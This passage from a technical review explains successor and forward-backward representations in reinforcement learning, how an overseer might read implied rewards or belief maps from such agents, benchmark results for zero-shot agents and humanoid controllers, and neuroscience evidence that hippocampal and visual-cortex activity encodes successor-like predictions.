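Any other reward with the same z must equal r̂ + u for some u such that u(s)B(s) averages to zero. Since r̂ is a weighted sum of the entries of B, the product r̂u also averages to zero. Hence

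average of (r̂ + u)² = average of r̂² + average of u²

The last term can't be negative, so r̂ has the smallest average square of any reward that yields z. Adding u to the reward doesn't change z, so it doesn't change what the agent does.

In the example with three entries, the reward splits up like this:

| Room | Designer's reward r | Implied reward r̂ | Invisible part u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
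| Vase room | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Corridor | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Goal | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The invisible part can be any size. A penalty of 100 in the Vase room together with a reward of 99 in the Corridor would give the same z and r̂.

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) show in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that F contains the successor features of C^(−1)B, which makes F·z the policy's Q-function for exactly the implied reward r̂. So if the FB equations hold, the agent ranks its actions by r̂, even when the designer's reward r is different.

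The individual entries of z and B have no meaning on their own, because one can multiply B and z by any invertible matrix, and adjust F to match, without changing the agent's behaviour. Both readouts also stay the same, so they are better to inspect than the raw vectors. However, many systems rescale z to a fixed length, since the overall scale of the rewards doesn't affect which policy is best. An overseer can then recover only the relative sizes of the implied rewards.

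An agent can also navigate well when the implied reward is a very blurred version of the true one. Touati and Ollivier describe a ring of rooms in which a B with two entries, the cosine and sine of the room's position, is enough to find the shortest way to any room. If there are 12 rooms and the data covers them equally, the implied reward for reaching one of them is a cosine wave around the ring, and the rooms next door get 87% of the goal's reward. The agent still reaches the right room, but r̂ shows only roughly how much more the goal is worth than its neighbours.

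How much an overseer learns from r̂ depends on where z came from. If the operator computed z from a known reward r, comparing r with r̂ shows which parts of the instruction the agent has lost. This comparison would have exposed the problem with the vase before the robot moved. The overseer could learn more from r̂ when nobody wrote down a reward, for example when z is the average of B over a demonstration. But Di Ventura and colleagues point out that different rewards can produce indistinguishable behaviour, so r̂ is only one of many rewards that could explain what the agent does.

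No published study seems to test either readout as an oversight tool. Researchers have mostly judged FB agents by how well they perform tasks. A fair test would be to give overseers the z of an agent whose reward they don't know and measure whether r̂ helps them predict what the agent does in new situations.

### Performance on benchmarks

In their 2021 experiments, Touati and Ollivier compared FB agents with agents trained specifically to reach goals, in two mazes, a simulated robot arm and *Ms. Pacman*. Performance rose with d, and the best FB agents matched the goal-trained ones. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* was the first broad test, comparing FB with ten kinds of successor features on 13 tasks. The tasks were reaching 20 goals in a maze and making three simulated bodies walk, run, jump and so on. The reference for each task was TD3, a standard algorithm, trained on the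 same stored data with the task's rewards. FB reached 81% of the reference score on average and 85% on the best data set, and the next best method reached 74%. All the environments were deterministic and fairly small.

Harder benchmarks have since shown how much is missing. Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) compare zero-shot methods on simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control suite (DMC) and on OGBench, a set of navigation and manipulation tasks whose training data doesn't demonstrate the tasks themselves:

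| Method | DMC, average return | OGBench, average success | Moving two cubes | Solving a 3×3 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 648.2 | 39.0% | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| TD-JEPA | 661.2 | 38.0% | 3.6% | 15.6% |
| RLDP | 610.2 | 27.1% | 3.8% | 14.6% |

FB is still competitive on average, but it almost completely fails at moving two cubes. RLDP, from *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), learns features by predicting the next state's features, with a penalty to prevent collapse. In that paper, RLDP was competitive with more complex successor-measure methods, but on OGBench it is well behind FB.

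Yao and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to training the predictions and the policy together. The policy may choose actions that never occur in the data, and the predictions for those actions are often too optimistic. Their method avoids this by predicting what happens if the agent takes a short sequence of actions and then behaves like whoever collected the data. The method reached 655.2 on DMC and 38.6% on OGBench when used to guide a weak imitation policy, though it guided the policy differently on each benchmark. This approach seems worthwhile for performance but not for oversight, because the predictions no longer describe the agent's own future.

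Some of the failures come from the choice of z. Averaging r(s)B(s) amounts to a least-squares fit of the reward. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when most states have low rewards, this fit can be poor at the few states with high rewards. The implied reward may then be high where the real reward is low. The paper's method starts from the least-squares z and adjusts it to widen the gap between states with high and low rewards, which raised FB's success on OGBench from 40.8% to 44.8%. The adjusted z fits the reward as a whole less well but produces a better policy, so an overseer can't assume that the z with the most accurate r̂ gives the best policy.

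More dimensions don't necessarily help either. Tu and colleagues varied d for HILP, a related method whose features reflect travel times between states. In one maze, with the same number of reward samples, HILP's success rate with least squares fell from 74.3% at d = 50 to 9.2% at d = 500. With the adjusted z, it stayed between 79% and 88% for every d they tried.

Poor data coverage is harder to repair after training. In *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026) applied FB to tasks that trade off several objectives, such as speed against energy use. Plain FB did poorly, probably because exploration without rewards doesn't concentrate on the states that matter for those objectives. The agent did much better when it explored and trained with values of z computed from the objectives. But this requires knowing the objectives during training,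 so the method loses some of FB's generality.

### Humanoid control

A behavioural foundation model is an agent trained in advance to carry out many tasks on request. The best-known example built on FB is Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, report that plain FB training on limited data tends to collapse to a few policies of little use. They therefore added a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the agent's movements from those in about 29 hours of human motion recordings, and rewarded the agent for movements that resemble the human ones.

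Across 45 reward functions, 50 target poses and the imitation of recorded movements, the model achieved 73.4% of the scores of the best specialised algorithms. On the reward functions alone, it reached 61% of the score of TD3, which was retrained from scratch for each function, and a larger version of the model reached 72%. The model struggled with movements on the ground and others very different from the recordings. It couldn't navigate or handle objects because it senses only its own body.

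Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, applied the approach to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They trained the model in simulation while randomly varying masses, friction and sensor noise, to help it cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. The robot could follow movements, adopt poses and maximise new rewards without retraining. These precautions lowered the average return on reward tasks in simulation to 221.9, compared with 299.3 for a version that had full information and no random variation. Li and colleagues call the representation "explainable" and see it as a way for operators to direct the robot.

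In both humanoid systems, r̂ is only part of what the policy maximises. Meta Motivo's policy maximises F·z plus a term for resembling human movement, and BFM-Zero adds another term that penalises unsafe behaviour such as pushing joints to their limits. F·B can still predict where the robot will go, because F learns from how the policy actually behaves. But r̂ omits the extra terms, and their effect can be large. Human judges rated Meta Motivo more human-like than TD3 in 83% of comparisons on the reward tasks, even though TD3 collected more reward. An overseer who looked only at r̂ could not explain this difference.

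## Evidence for successor predictions in people and animals

An overseer of an agent built on successor features or an FB representation knows where to find the agent's predictions. Nobody knows where a brain would hold such predictions, so researchers who suspect that people and animals make them have to infer them from choices and recordings of neural activity. An overseer would be in much the same position with an artificial network that nobody designed to contain M.

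### A test for out-of-date predictions

A learner with a stored M can adjust at once when rewards change but not when routes change, and psychologists have turned this weakness into a test. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes the usual design. A participant first learns two sequences of three pictures, say A → B → C and X → Y → Z, each followed by a reward. Suppose C earns 10 points and Z earns 1. The experimenter then shows only the later part of each sequence, starting from B or Y, with one of two changes:

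- In reward revaluation, the rewards trade places, so C earns 1 and Z earns 10.
- In transition revaluation, the routes cross over, so B leads to Z and Y leads to C, while C still earns 10 and Z still earns 1.

Finally, the participant chooses between A and X without having seen either since the change. X is now the better choice in both versions. With γ = 0.9, different learners give A and X these values:

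| Learner | After the rewards change | After the routes change |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values (model-free) | A 8.1, X 0.81 | A 8.1, X 0.81 |
| Stored M | A 0.81, X 8.1 | A 8.1, X 0.81 |
| Simulation (model-based) | A 0.81, X 8.1 | A 0.81, X 8.1 |

When the routes change, the learner with a stored M corrects only the nearby rows, B and Y, like the robot with the locked door. Its row for A still gives 0.81 expected visits to C.

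Russek and colleagues simulated the reward version in a maze, alongside the detour test in which their agent headed for the barrier. The agent first learned M by wandering at random. The simulation then put it on a rewarded square several times, without letting it walk there. On the agent's first trial from the start of the maze, its values already favored the shortest path. A value learner that could look one step ahead had learned nothing about the route. No parameter settings allowed an algorithm that failed one of these tests to pass it.

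Momennejad and colleagues (2017) gave people both versions of the test in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. Participants changed their preferences in both, but more readily when the rewards had changed than when the routes had. Bono, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*, list this asymmetry as consistent with the successor representation. But a stored M can't fully explain the results, because people relying on it alone couldn't adjust to new routes at all. Momennejad and colleagues therefore favoured a hybrid account, in which people combine stored successor predictions with some simulation or replay of past experience.

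Russek and colleagues looked beyond a stored M for a similar reason, since some early experiments suggest that animals can take detours correctly. They proposed two remedies. In the first, the agent learns the one-step transitions and recomputes M from them just before it chooses. This handles a blocked path, but their version assumes that the agent will behave as it did before, so it can still miss a new reward off its usual routes. In the second, the agent replays remembered steps while resting. After the routes change, replaying the step from A to B moves the row for A towards the corrected row for B. If people do this, a rest before the final choice should help them.

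A simpler explanation is that people simulate the future but learn new routes more slowly than new rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026), which reports revaluation tests on 130 low-risk drinkers, includes a simulated planner of this kind, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. After seeing the new routes once, this planner assigns a probability of only 0.3 to B leading to Z. Ignoring discounting, A is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 and X is worth 3.7, so it wrongly prefers A. After seeing the new rewards once, it values C at 1.9 and Z at 9.1 and correctly prefers X, so its choices in both tests match those of a learner with a stored M.

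More exposure would distinguish the planner from a learner with a stored M. After a second look at the new routes, the planner's probability rises to 0.51 and X overtakes A, 5.59 to 5.41. The learner with a stored M would still prefer A after a hundred looks, unless it also replayed the step from A to B. A person might also solve the task by recalling particular events, first the step from A to B and then the recent one from B to Z. Asymmetric adjustment is therefore good evidence against pure value learning, but weaker evidence that people store M.

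### Place cells as columns of M

The hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, contains neurons called place cells. Each place cell fires mainly when the animal is in a particular area, called the cell's place field. In *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017) proposed that place cells signal where the animal expects to be, whereas the traditional view is that they signal where it is now.

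In this theory, each cell stands for one place s′ and fires in proportion to M(s, s′) when the animal is at s. The activity of all the cells at one moment corresponds to a row of M, and the activity of one cell across all the animal's positions corresponds to a column. For the robot in the four rooms, the cell for the Vase room would fire at its full rate in that room, at 0.9 times that rate at Start, and not at all at Goal.

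In an open space, a place cell that predicts future visits to a spot is hard to distinguish from one that only signals the animal's current position. If an animal wanders at random along a long corridor, with γ = 0.9, a predictive cell should fire at about 63% of its peak one step away from its spot and 39% two steps away, on either side. This looks like an ordinary place field. But if the animal always walks from left to right, the cell should fire at 90% of its peak one step before the spot, 81% two steps before, and not at all once the animal has passed. A cell that only signalled the current position would have the same field in both cases. Recordings from rats that ran repeatedly in one direction show that place fields stretch backwards along the track.

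Stachenfeld and colleagues found other matches between place cells and successor predictions. Place fields usually stop at walls, as successor predictions should if the animal can't cross them. When experimenters blocked a path and forced rats to take a detour, the fields near the barrier changed most. Carvalho and colleagues add that training rats to switch between foraging and directed routes can markedly alter place-cell firing, whereas a purely geometric map wouldn't need to change when only the rat's policy does.

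The evidence on how rewards affect place fields is less clear. In one experiment, rats swam around a ring-shaped pool until they found a hidden platform. More place fields were centred on the segment with the platform than on any other, and the segment before it had the second most. The theory can explain this crowding, because the rats lingered at the platform and approached it from one direction. But it also predicts larger fields near the platform, whereas the fields there were about the same size as elsewhere. Stachenfeld and colleagues accept that the theory doesn't yet fully explain the effects of reward.

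Place fields might crowd near rewards and objects without any prediction. Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki (2026), in *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs*, object that earlier models fixed the positions of the place fields in advance. Their model starts from simulated signals from the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input. One layer turns these signals into place-like activity, and a second layer learns successor features from that activity. The model reproduces both the crowding and the backward stretch of the fields. But they gave it 600 reward-related cells in the reward task and 600 object cells in the object task, as many as there were grid cells. These inputs mark the important places before the second layer predicts anything, so crowding is poor evidence that an animal expects to go there. The backward stretch is better evidence because it depends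 on the direction of travel.

### Grid cells and the eigenvectors of M

Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex, fire at many separate spots that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest that they represent the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a pattern that keeps its shape when the matrix multiplies it and changes only in scale. If v is an eigenvector of T, with Tv = λv, then every term γ^t T^t in the series for M multiplies v by (γλ)^t. Adding up the terms gives

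Mv = v/(1 − γλ)

M therefore has the same eigenvectors as T for every discount factor, and γ only changes their weights.

For an animal that wanders at random around a ring of 12 rooms, the eigenvectors are waves of activity around the ring, apart from one flat pattern. A wave with k crests has λ = cos(30° × k), which gives these weights:

| Crests around the ring | Weight at γ = 0.9 | Weight at γ = 0.99 |
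|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Broad waves contribute most to M, so an animal could keep only those and still have a reasonable, smoothed version of M. Stachenfeld and colleagues show in simulation that this smoothing can correct noisy predictions and fill gaps while the animal is still learning. The smoothing follows the routes an animal can take, so it does not spread predictions through walls.

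In two dimensions, the waves form repeating patterns that resemble the firing patterns of grid cells once negative values are set to zero. Both the simulated patterns and real grids tend to line up with the walls of a square box, vary more in orientation in a circular one, and differ between the two halves of a trapezoidal one.

The eigenvectors of the successor representation are far from an exact match for grid cells. In a rectangular room, the eigenvectors can have different spacings along the two walls, while a real grid's spacing is roughly the same in all directions. Carvalho and colleagues point out that the eigenvectors also lack the hexagonal pattern, except in hexagonal environments. Extra constraints, such as allowing only positive firing rates, improve the match. But as Stachenfeld and colleagues acknowledge, related calculations on ordinary, non-predictive place fields also produce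 grid-like patterns. Grid cells are therefore much weaker evidence for successor predictions than the backward stretch of place fields. An observer could also learn little about an animal's plans from grid cells, since these eigenvectors depend mostly on the layout of the environment and only weakly on policy.

### Reading anticipated events from the human brain

Successor predictions can also concern things other than places. Stachenfeld and colleagues applied the theory to an experiment in which people watched sequences of abstract images, where each image was usually followed by another from the same cluster. Images with similar successors evoked similar patterns of activity in the hippocampus, as would be expected if the activity represented rows of M. But images that share successors in these sequences usually share predecessors too, so we can't tell from this result whether the activity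 represents the images that tend to come next or those that tend to come before.

Ekman, Kusch and de Lange (2023), in *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex*, tested whether the brain's predictions run only forward in a sequence. They showed 35 people four dots in rapid succession, always in the same places and in the same order, A, B, C, D. After more than 500 showings, they occasionally presented just one of the dots. If the brain predicts successors, showing B alone should produce responses at the empty locations of C and D but not at A. If the brain instead fills in everything that belongs with B, which researchers call pattern completion, it should respond equally at A, C and D.

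The researchers measured brain activity with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. While a dot was on the screen, activity in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, was clearly higher at the locations of dots that came later in the sequence than at those of dots that came earlier. Even a single location, such as B's, showed more activity when it came after the dot on the screen than when it came before. A successor model also fitted V1 activity better than a pattern-completion model, although this comparison was much closer (p = 0.028, without correction for multiple tests). The next visual area, V2, showed no reliable effect.

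The hippocampus doesn't have such a precise map of the visual field, so Ekman and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the eight possible dot locations from hippocampal activity while people viewed single dots. It was right 15% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When dots were missing, the classifier's output across the group still favoured later locations in the sequence. This preference peaked about 4.7 seconds after the dot that was shown, which seems to have triggered it.

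The predictions didn't reach far. The average discount factor in V1 was 0.14, so if the dot on the screen counts as 1, the next dot counts as 0.14 and the one after it as 0.02. An observer could learn something about what the person expected next, but almost nothing about the rest of the sequence. A further analysis of the hippocampus found activity that faded with distance into both the past and the future, which a pure successor code wouldn't produce.

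This experiment is probably the clearest demonstration that researchers can read an anticipated event from brain activity when the event never happens. The conditions were very favourable, with one fixed sequence, hundreds of repetitions and a separate session to measure how the brain responded to each location. The participants also didn't choose where the sequence went, so the predictions couldn't reflect a policy.

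### Longer predictions in the subiculum

In *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2026) looked for longer-range predictions in the subiculum, the main output region of the hippocampus. Many of its neurons fire along walls, and some fire in corners. An older theory explains the wall responses by supposing that each neuron prefers a wall at a particular distance and direction. Bennett and colleagues instead built successor features from simulated place cells, using the recorded paths of real rats and mice. The animals often ran along walls and paused in corners, so the successor features stretched along walls and joined neighbouring corners.

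The simulated population resembled the real one. About 36% of simulated cells counted as boundary cells, compared with 41% of recorded cells. In a square box, 5% of simulated cells counted as corner cells, compared with 7% of recorded cells. Boundary responses in both populations were concentrated near the walls, whereas in standard versions of the older theory they are spread evenly over distances and directions.

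Bennett and colleagues then compared the overall spatial structure of each model with recordings from the subiculum and from CA1, the part of the hippocampus that feeds into it. The scores are average correlations:

| Model | Subiculum | CA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Successor features from real paths | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Successor features from random paths | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Place cells without prediction | 0.79 | 0.81 |

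The successor model based on real paths did reliably better than the other two in the subiculum, but had no reliable advantage over either in CA1. The CA1 result is a problem for the original theory, which drew much of its support from CA1 place cells. The test conditions may partly explain it, because the animals foraged freely in open boxes, where their movements are much less predictable than on a one-way track.

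A high correlation alone is weak evidence for the successor model, because a model with no prediction in it also reaches about 0.8 in both regions. Someone who tested only the successor model and found a correlation of 0.85 could easily conclude that they had found M.

The best discount factor, γ, was about 0.995 for the subiculum and 0.9 for CA1. Converting these values to seconds requires the length of a step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the weights fall to 37% after −0.1/ln γ seconds, which is about 20 seconds for the subiculum and 1 second for CA1. Bennett and colleagues don't yet know whether this difference persists when animals pursue goals or change their behaviour.

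Even a perfect fit would show more about the animals' habits than their intentions. The model learned from the longest path in each dataset, which usually came from a different animal than the one whose neural activity it was compared with. It succeeded because rodents in boxes tend to behave alike. An observer could infer from such activity that rats keep to the walls, but not which corner a particular rat was about to visit.

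### How neurons could learn M

The theory is more plausible if a brain could learn M. The temporal-difference rule needs an error signal for every predicted state, and researchers haven't found such signals in the hippocampus. They do know of spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a connection strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. But this works over tens of milliseconds, and an animal takes seconds to walk from one place to another.

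A hippocampal rhythm called theta could bridge the gap. It repeats 8 to 10 times a second, and within each cycle place cells fire in the order of their locations along the animal's path, from just behind it to just ahead. In *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession*, George, de Cothi and colleagues (2023) simulated an animal running one way around a 5-metre track for 30 minutes. The connections learned from spike timing accounted for 87% of the variation in a successor matrix learned by temporal differences. Without the theta sequences, the figure was 63%, and the connections no longer reflected the direction of travel. In a two-room environment, the full model reached 74%. Unlike real connections, the model's connections can switch between exciting and inhibiting another neuron.

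Bono and colleagues proved that a different spiking network learns M by a rule equivalent to a standard temporal-difference algorithm. The network updates its predictions step by step during normal movement, but during fast replay it behaves more as if it were averaging over complete past journeys. The discount factor in their model depends on how long the animal stays in a place and how strongly the neurons fire, so it isn't a fixed preference. A change in a place field's shape may therefore mean that the animal expects to go somewhere new, or only that it stayed longer in one place.

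The learning rule also affects what an observer could read out of neural activity. In *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations*, Keck, Barry and colleagues (2025) studied a rule that strengthens connections between neurons that are active close together in time, whichever fires first. Experiments suggest that such a rule operates in CA3, a region that feeds into CA1. Keck and colleagues showed that the rule learns the successor representation of a process that averages the animal's real movements equally with the same movements in reverse. If an animal only runs clockwise around a ring, the averaged process is equally likely to move in either direction, so the neural activity would give the same prediction as for an animal that only runs anticlockwise.

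This also shows how past behaviour could shape place fields without any prediction. Suppose neurons keep a fading record of where the animal has recently been. If the animal wanders evenly in both directions, it tends to come from the same places it tends to go to, so the record looks exactly like M. When the animal travels only one way, the two differ, because a record of the past would keep a cell firing after the animal had left the cell's place, while a prediction would make the cell fire before the animal arrived. The backward stretch of CA1 fields therefore favours prediction over such a record. But simply linking each place to the next can also produce the stretch, and George and colleagues' model does essentially that. Calling the result a prediction or an association seems to be mostly a choice of words, since the connections end up close to M either way.

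### Forward sweeps and replay

Some hippocampal activity looks more like simulation than like a stored table. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that when rats paused at a choice point in a maze, the position encoded by their place cells ran ahead down one arm and then the other. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found in 2013 that before rats crossed an open arena, their place cells often fired in a sequence that traced a path to a remembered goal. These sequences predicted where the rat would go next, even when it had never travelled from that starting point to that goal.

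A stored M can't easily explain this last finding, because M reflects the animal's usual behaviour. Stachenfeld and colleagues say that a new reward should alter place fields only after the animal has repeatedly behaved differently. If a rat has just learned where today's food is, its M still reflects the routes it took before, while a forward sweep can already lead to the food.

Sweeps and successor predictions also differ in format. If the robot tosses a coin at Start, its row of M contains 0.45 for the Vase room and 0.45 for the Corridor at the same time. A simulation would run through the Vase room and then Goal, and perhaps through the Corridor and then Goal a moment later. A sweep takes only a fraction of a second. Recordings of individual neurons are fast enough to distinguish it from a successor prediction, but functional MRI generally isn't, because it adds up activity over several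 seconds. In the experiment by Ekman and colleagues, a rapid sweep from B to C to D would also have produced more activity at later dots than at earlier ones, so their results count against pattern completion but not against simulation.

Drug experiments provide some evidence that sweeps alone don't produce the lasting backward stretch of place fields, and that the animal also has to learn something. Stachenfeld and colleagues cite work with drugs that block NMDA receptors, which many forms of learning in the brain require. The drugs disrupted the stretch but left the timing of spikes within the theta rhythm intact. We would expect this result from George and colleagues' model, which uses the sweeps to train the connections.

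The brain could well use both simulation and the successor matrix M. Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest that an animal might simulate a few steps and then use a row of M to estimate everything beyond them. The animal could then respond to a nearby obstacle without simulating the whole journey, but an obstacle beyond the simulated steps would still mislead it if M was out of date.

Replay could help to correct that. While an animal rests or sleeps, its place cells often run quickly through sequences from earlier experience. Carvalho and colleagues report that forward replay is more common before a journey and that reverse replay tends to follow a reward. Forward replay may be planning, but it could equally be training M, as in the models by Bono and colleagues and Russek and colleagues. A replayed path to food therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the animal is about to take it.

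### Do choices depend on the predictions?

Even if a brain region contains successor predictions, the animal may not use them to make choices. Ekman and colleagues found no correlation between the strength of people's predictions in V1 and their accuracy in the experiment's task (r = 0.05). The task was to notice a slight delay before the last dot, so better predictions of where it would appear may not have helped much. In the experiments that Bennett and colleagues analysed, the animals had no task beyond exploring.

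In *Neural evidence for the successor representation in choice evaluation*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which a person relying on an out-of-date M would make particular mistakes, and decoded upcoming states from activity in sensory cortex while people were choosing. These mistakes were correlated with activity representing the states that an out-of-date M would wrongly predict. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between neural activity and M, because an accurate simulation wouldn't produce the same wrong expectations. But a simulation based on slowly learned transitions might, and a correlation can't show that the activity caused the choice.

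To show that, researchers would have to change the prediction and see whether the choice changes. In the picture task, they would weaken the activity for C while a person considers A. If the person chooses by multiplying M by the rewards, A should become less attractive, and by more when C is worth 10 points than when it is worth 1. Damaging a whole region is too crude a test. Stachenfeld and colleagues cite studies in which entorhinal lesions impaired navigation but not the recognition of places, which fits the idea that grid cells help with planning. But the lesions also disrupted the order in which hippocampal cells fired, so they would have interfered with forward sweeps as well as with any stored M.

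## Belief maps that record expected outcomes during training

The designer of an artificial agent can have it record its predictions as it learns, whereas researchers have to search for them in a brain. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) is the most direct attempt to explain an agent's choices this way. Its agents learn ordinary Q-values and also keep a second table, the belief map H. For each state and action, H holds the discounted visits the agent expects to make afterwards. Yau and colleagues wanted explanations like those people give each other, and they cite an estimate that around 70% of everyday explanations refer to someone's intentions.

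### What a Q-value leaves out

Yau and colleagues argue that the agent needs the second table because nobody can recover the expected future from Q-values after training. In their example, the agent has two actions at the start, one leading to state 1 and the other to state 2. From either state, one action ends the run with a reward of 2 and the other with a reward of 1. Without discounting, both first actions have a Q-value of 2. Someone who sees only that the start is worth 2 can't tell which state the agent expects to pass through.

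The first theorem in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) goes well beyond this example, stating that explanations of this kind are impossible after training in any environment with more than one optimal policy. In the reviews NeurIPS published, one reviewer objected that a single counterexample shows only that such explanations aren't always possible. The objection seems right, since an agent that can open the same door with either of two buttons has two optimal policies, but both lead to the same rooms.

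Even in the original example, a reader with the full Q-table and a map of the environment could work out nearly everything. In state 1 the Q-values are 2 and 1, so the agent will take the action worth 2, and the same reasoning works in state 2. The reader couldn't predict the agent's choice at the start, where the Q-values are tied and the agent breaks the tie arbitrarily.

The theorem also doesn't rule out using other information. With the agent's policy and a simulator, one can run the agent forward and see where it goes. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) uses simulation to answer questions such as why an agent went up and then right instead of right and then up. It adds a bonus to the Q-values of the actions in the question, which produces a second policy to compare with the agent's own.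 *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation in a system where language models answer questions about a trained controller, because simulation works without retraining the controller. The theorem doesn't cover a network's internal activations either, and these may contain more information about the future than its Q-values.

But a simulation shows what will happen, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. After the door is locked, for example, a simulation will show the robot stuck in the Vase room, while a belief map recorded earlier will still show 8.1 expected visits to Goal. The case for belief maps therefore depends more on such differences than on the theorem.

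### Matching every update

The method adds one line to Q-learning. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it makes two updates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + η [1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here a* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′, and 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the present state and action and 0 everywhere else. The second line is nearly the rule for learning M, except that it counts pairs of states and actions and looks ahead using a*, even if the agent then explores and takes a different action. Yau and colleagues give matching rules for two other algorithms, Monte Carlo control and double Q-learning.

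H is consistent with Q if multiplying the expected visits by their rewards and adding up the results gives the Q-value, that is, if H(s, a)·R = Q(s, a) for every state and action. Yau and colleagues prove that this holds throughout training if both tables start at zero. At the beginning it is true because both sides are zero. Now suppose it is true before some update. The update changes only the entries for (s, a), and the new row multiplied by the rewards is

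(1 − η) H(s, a)·R + η [1(s, a)·R + γH(s′, a*)·R]

By assumption, H(s, a)·R is the old Q(s, a) and H(s′, a*)·R is Q(s′, a*). The term 1(s, a)·R is the reward r, provided that the reward depends only on the state and action. The expression therefore equals

(1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [r + γQ(s′, a*)]

which is exactly the new Q(s, a). The equality survives each update, so it holds after any number of them.

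The two tables can be consistent and still both be wrong. After three runs along the vase route, the robot's row for Start was 0.875, 0.45, 0, 0.101. With a reward of 1 at Goal, this gives a value of 0.101. A value learner would have the same value after those three runs, but the true value is 8.1. This is an advantage for explaining the agent, because H contains the same mistakes as the Q-values that the agent acts on.

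H is more a record of which visits, real or predicted, contributed to each Q-value than a belief. The agent never uses H to choose actions and would behave the same if H were deleted.

The proof fails for deep networks. There, H is a separate network from the Q-network, and both start with random weights, so they don't match even before training. The proof would still fail if both started at zero, because updating a network for one state also changes its outputs for other states, and nothing makes these changes match across the two networks. Yau and colleagues expect the H network to become approximately right with suitable training, but they warn that a wrong map could lead people to blame an agent for an intention it didn't have, or to "correct" behaviour that was fine. A successor-feature agent avoids the mismatch by computing Q from ψ instead of learning it separately.

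Size is another limitation. The small taxi game that Yau and colleagues used has 404 reachable states, according to the documentation of Gymnasium, a collection of standard test environments. With six actions in each state, the Q-table needs 2,424 entries and H needs about 5.9 million. Yau and colleagues suggest predicting a few human concepts instead, such as whether a chess piece will end up pinned, which would amount to using successor features. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) noted that nobody had shown that belief maps scale to complex environments. Their method splits a value by time step instead of by state.

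### Blackjack, Cartpole and Taxi

Yau and colleagues tested their maps in three simple environments. In Blackjack, the agent could take another card or stick, and it learned from 500,000 hands with η = 0.1 and γ = 1. An agent can't return to the same hand within a game, so without discounting, each entry of H is the expected probability of reaching that hand. When the agent held 10 and the dealer showed 7, the map for taking a card showed the agent drawing until its total was high, with a peak at 20. The peak at 20 makes sense because 4 of the 13 card values count as ten.

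The most interesting map came from a second Blackjack agent, which learned from a small, fixed set of stored hands and played badly. When this agent held 7 and the dealer showed 5, its map overestimated the probability of going bust after taking a card. No single card can take a total of 7 over 21, so these busts must come from later cards. The agent therefore tended to stick too early. The map shows the false expectation behind this cautious play, whereas a simulation can show only the play itself.

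This example is the best evidence that belief maps add something beyond simulation, and Yau and colleagues had to construct it. The reviewer who had objected to the theorem accepted that such cases can be engineered but wanted to see one in a realistic setting. The same criticism appears in NeurIPS's summary of the reviews.

In Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Yau and colleagues divided the positions and speeds into 162 cells, trained one agent with a table and another with a deep network, and compared the agents' maps with simulations. The simulations followed a single path, while the maps spread over many cells. They believe this is because the simulator starts from an exact position, while the agent sees only which cell it is in, and small differences within a cell soon lead to different futures. This is plausible, but they could have tested it by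 starting simulations from many positions in the same cell. If they are right, the average of those runs should look more like the map.

In Taxi, the agent collects a passenger on a small grid and drives them to a destination. At the start of a trip, the belief map shows several possible routes laid over each other, including the way to the passenger and the way back. As the taxi nears its destination, only a single shortest path remains.

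Yau and colleagues also compared the agent's best and second-best actions in Taxi. They subtracted one map from the other to see which visits the agent expects after only one of the actions, and separately showed the visits common to both. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them. Without rescaling, the same comparison for the robot at Start would show 0.9 visits to the Vase room for one door, 0.9 to the Corridor for the other, and 8.1 to Goal for both. With rescaling, Goal's entry would be 1 and the Vase room's about 0.11, which might look negligible.

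The published Q-values for three of these comparisons are informative in their own right:

| Best action | Q | Second-best action | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 7.7147 | South | 7.0777 |
| South | 11.87 | East | 7.6599 |
| North | −2.3744 | East | −5.204 |

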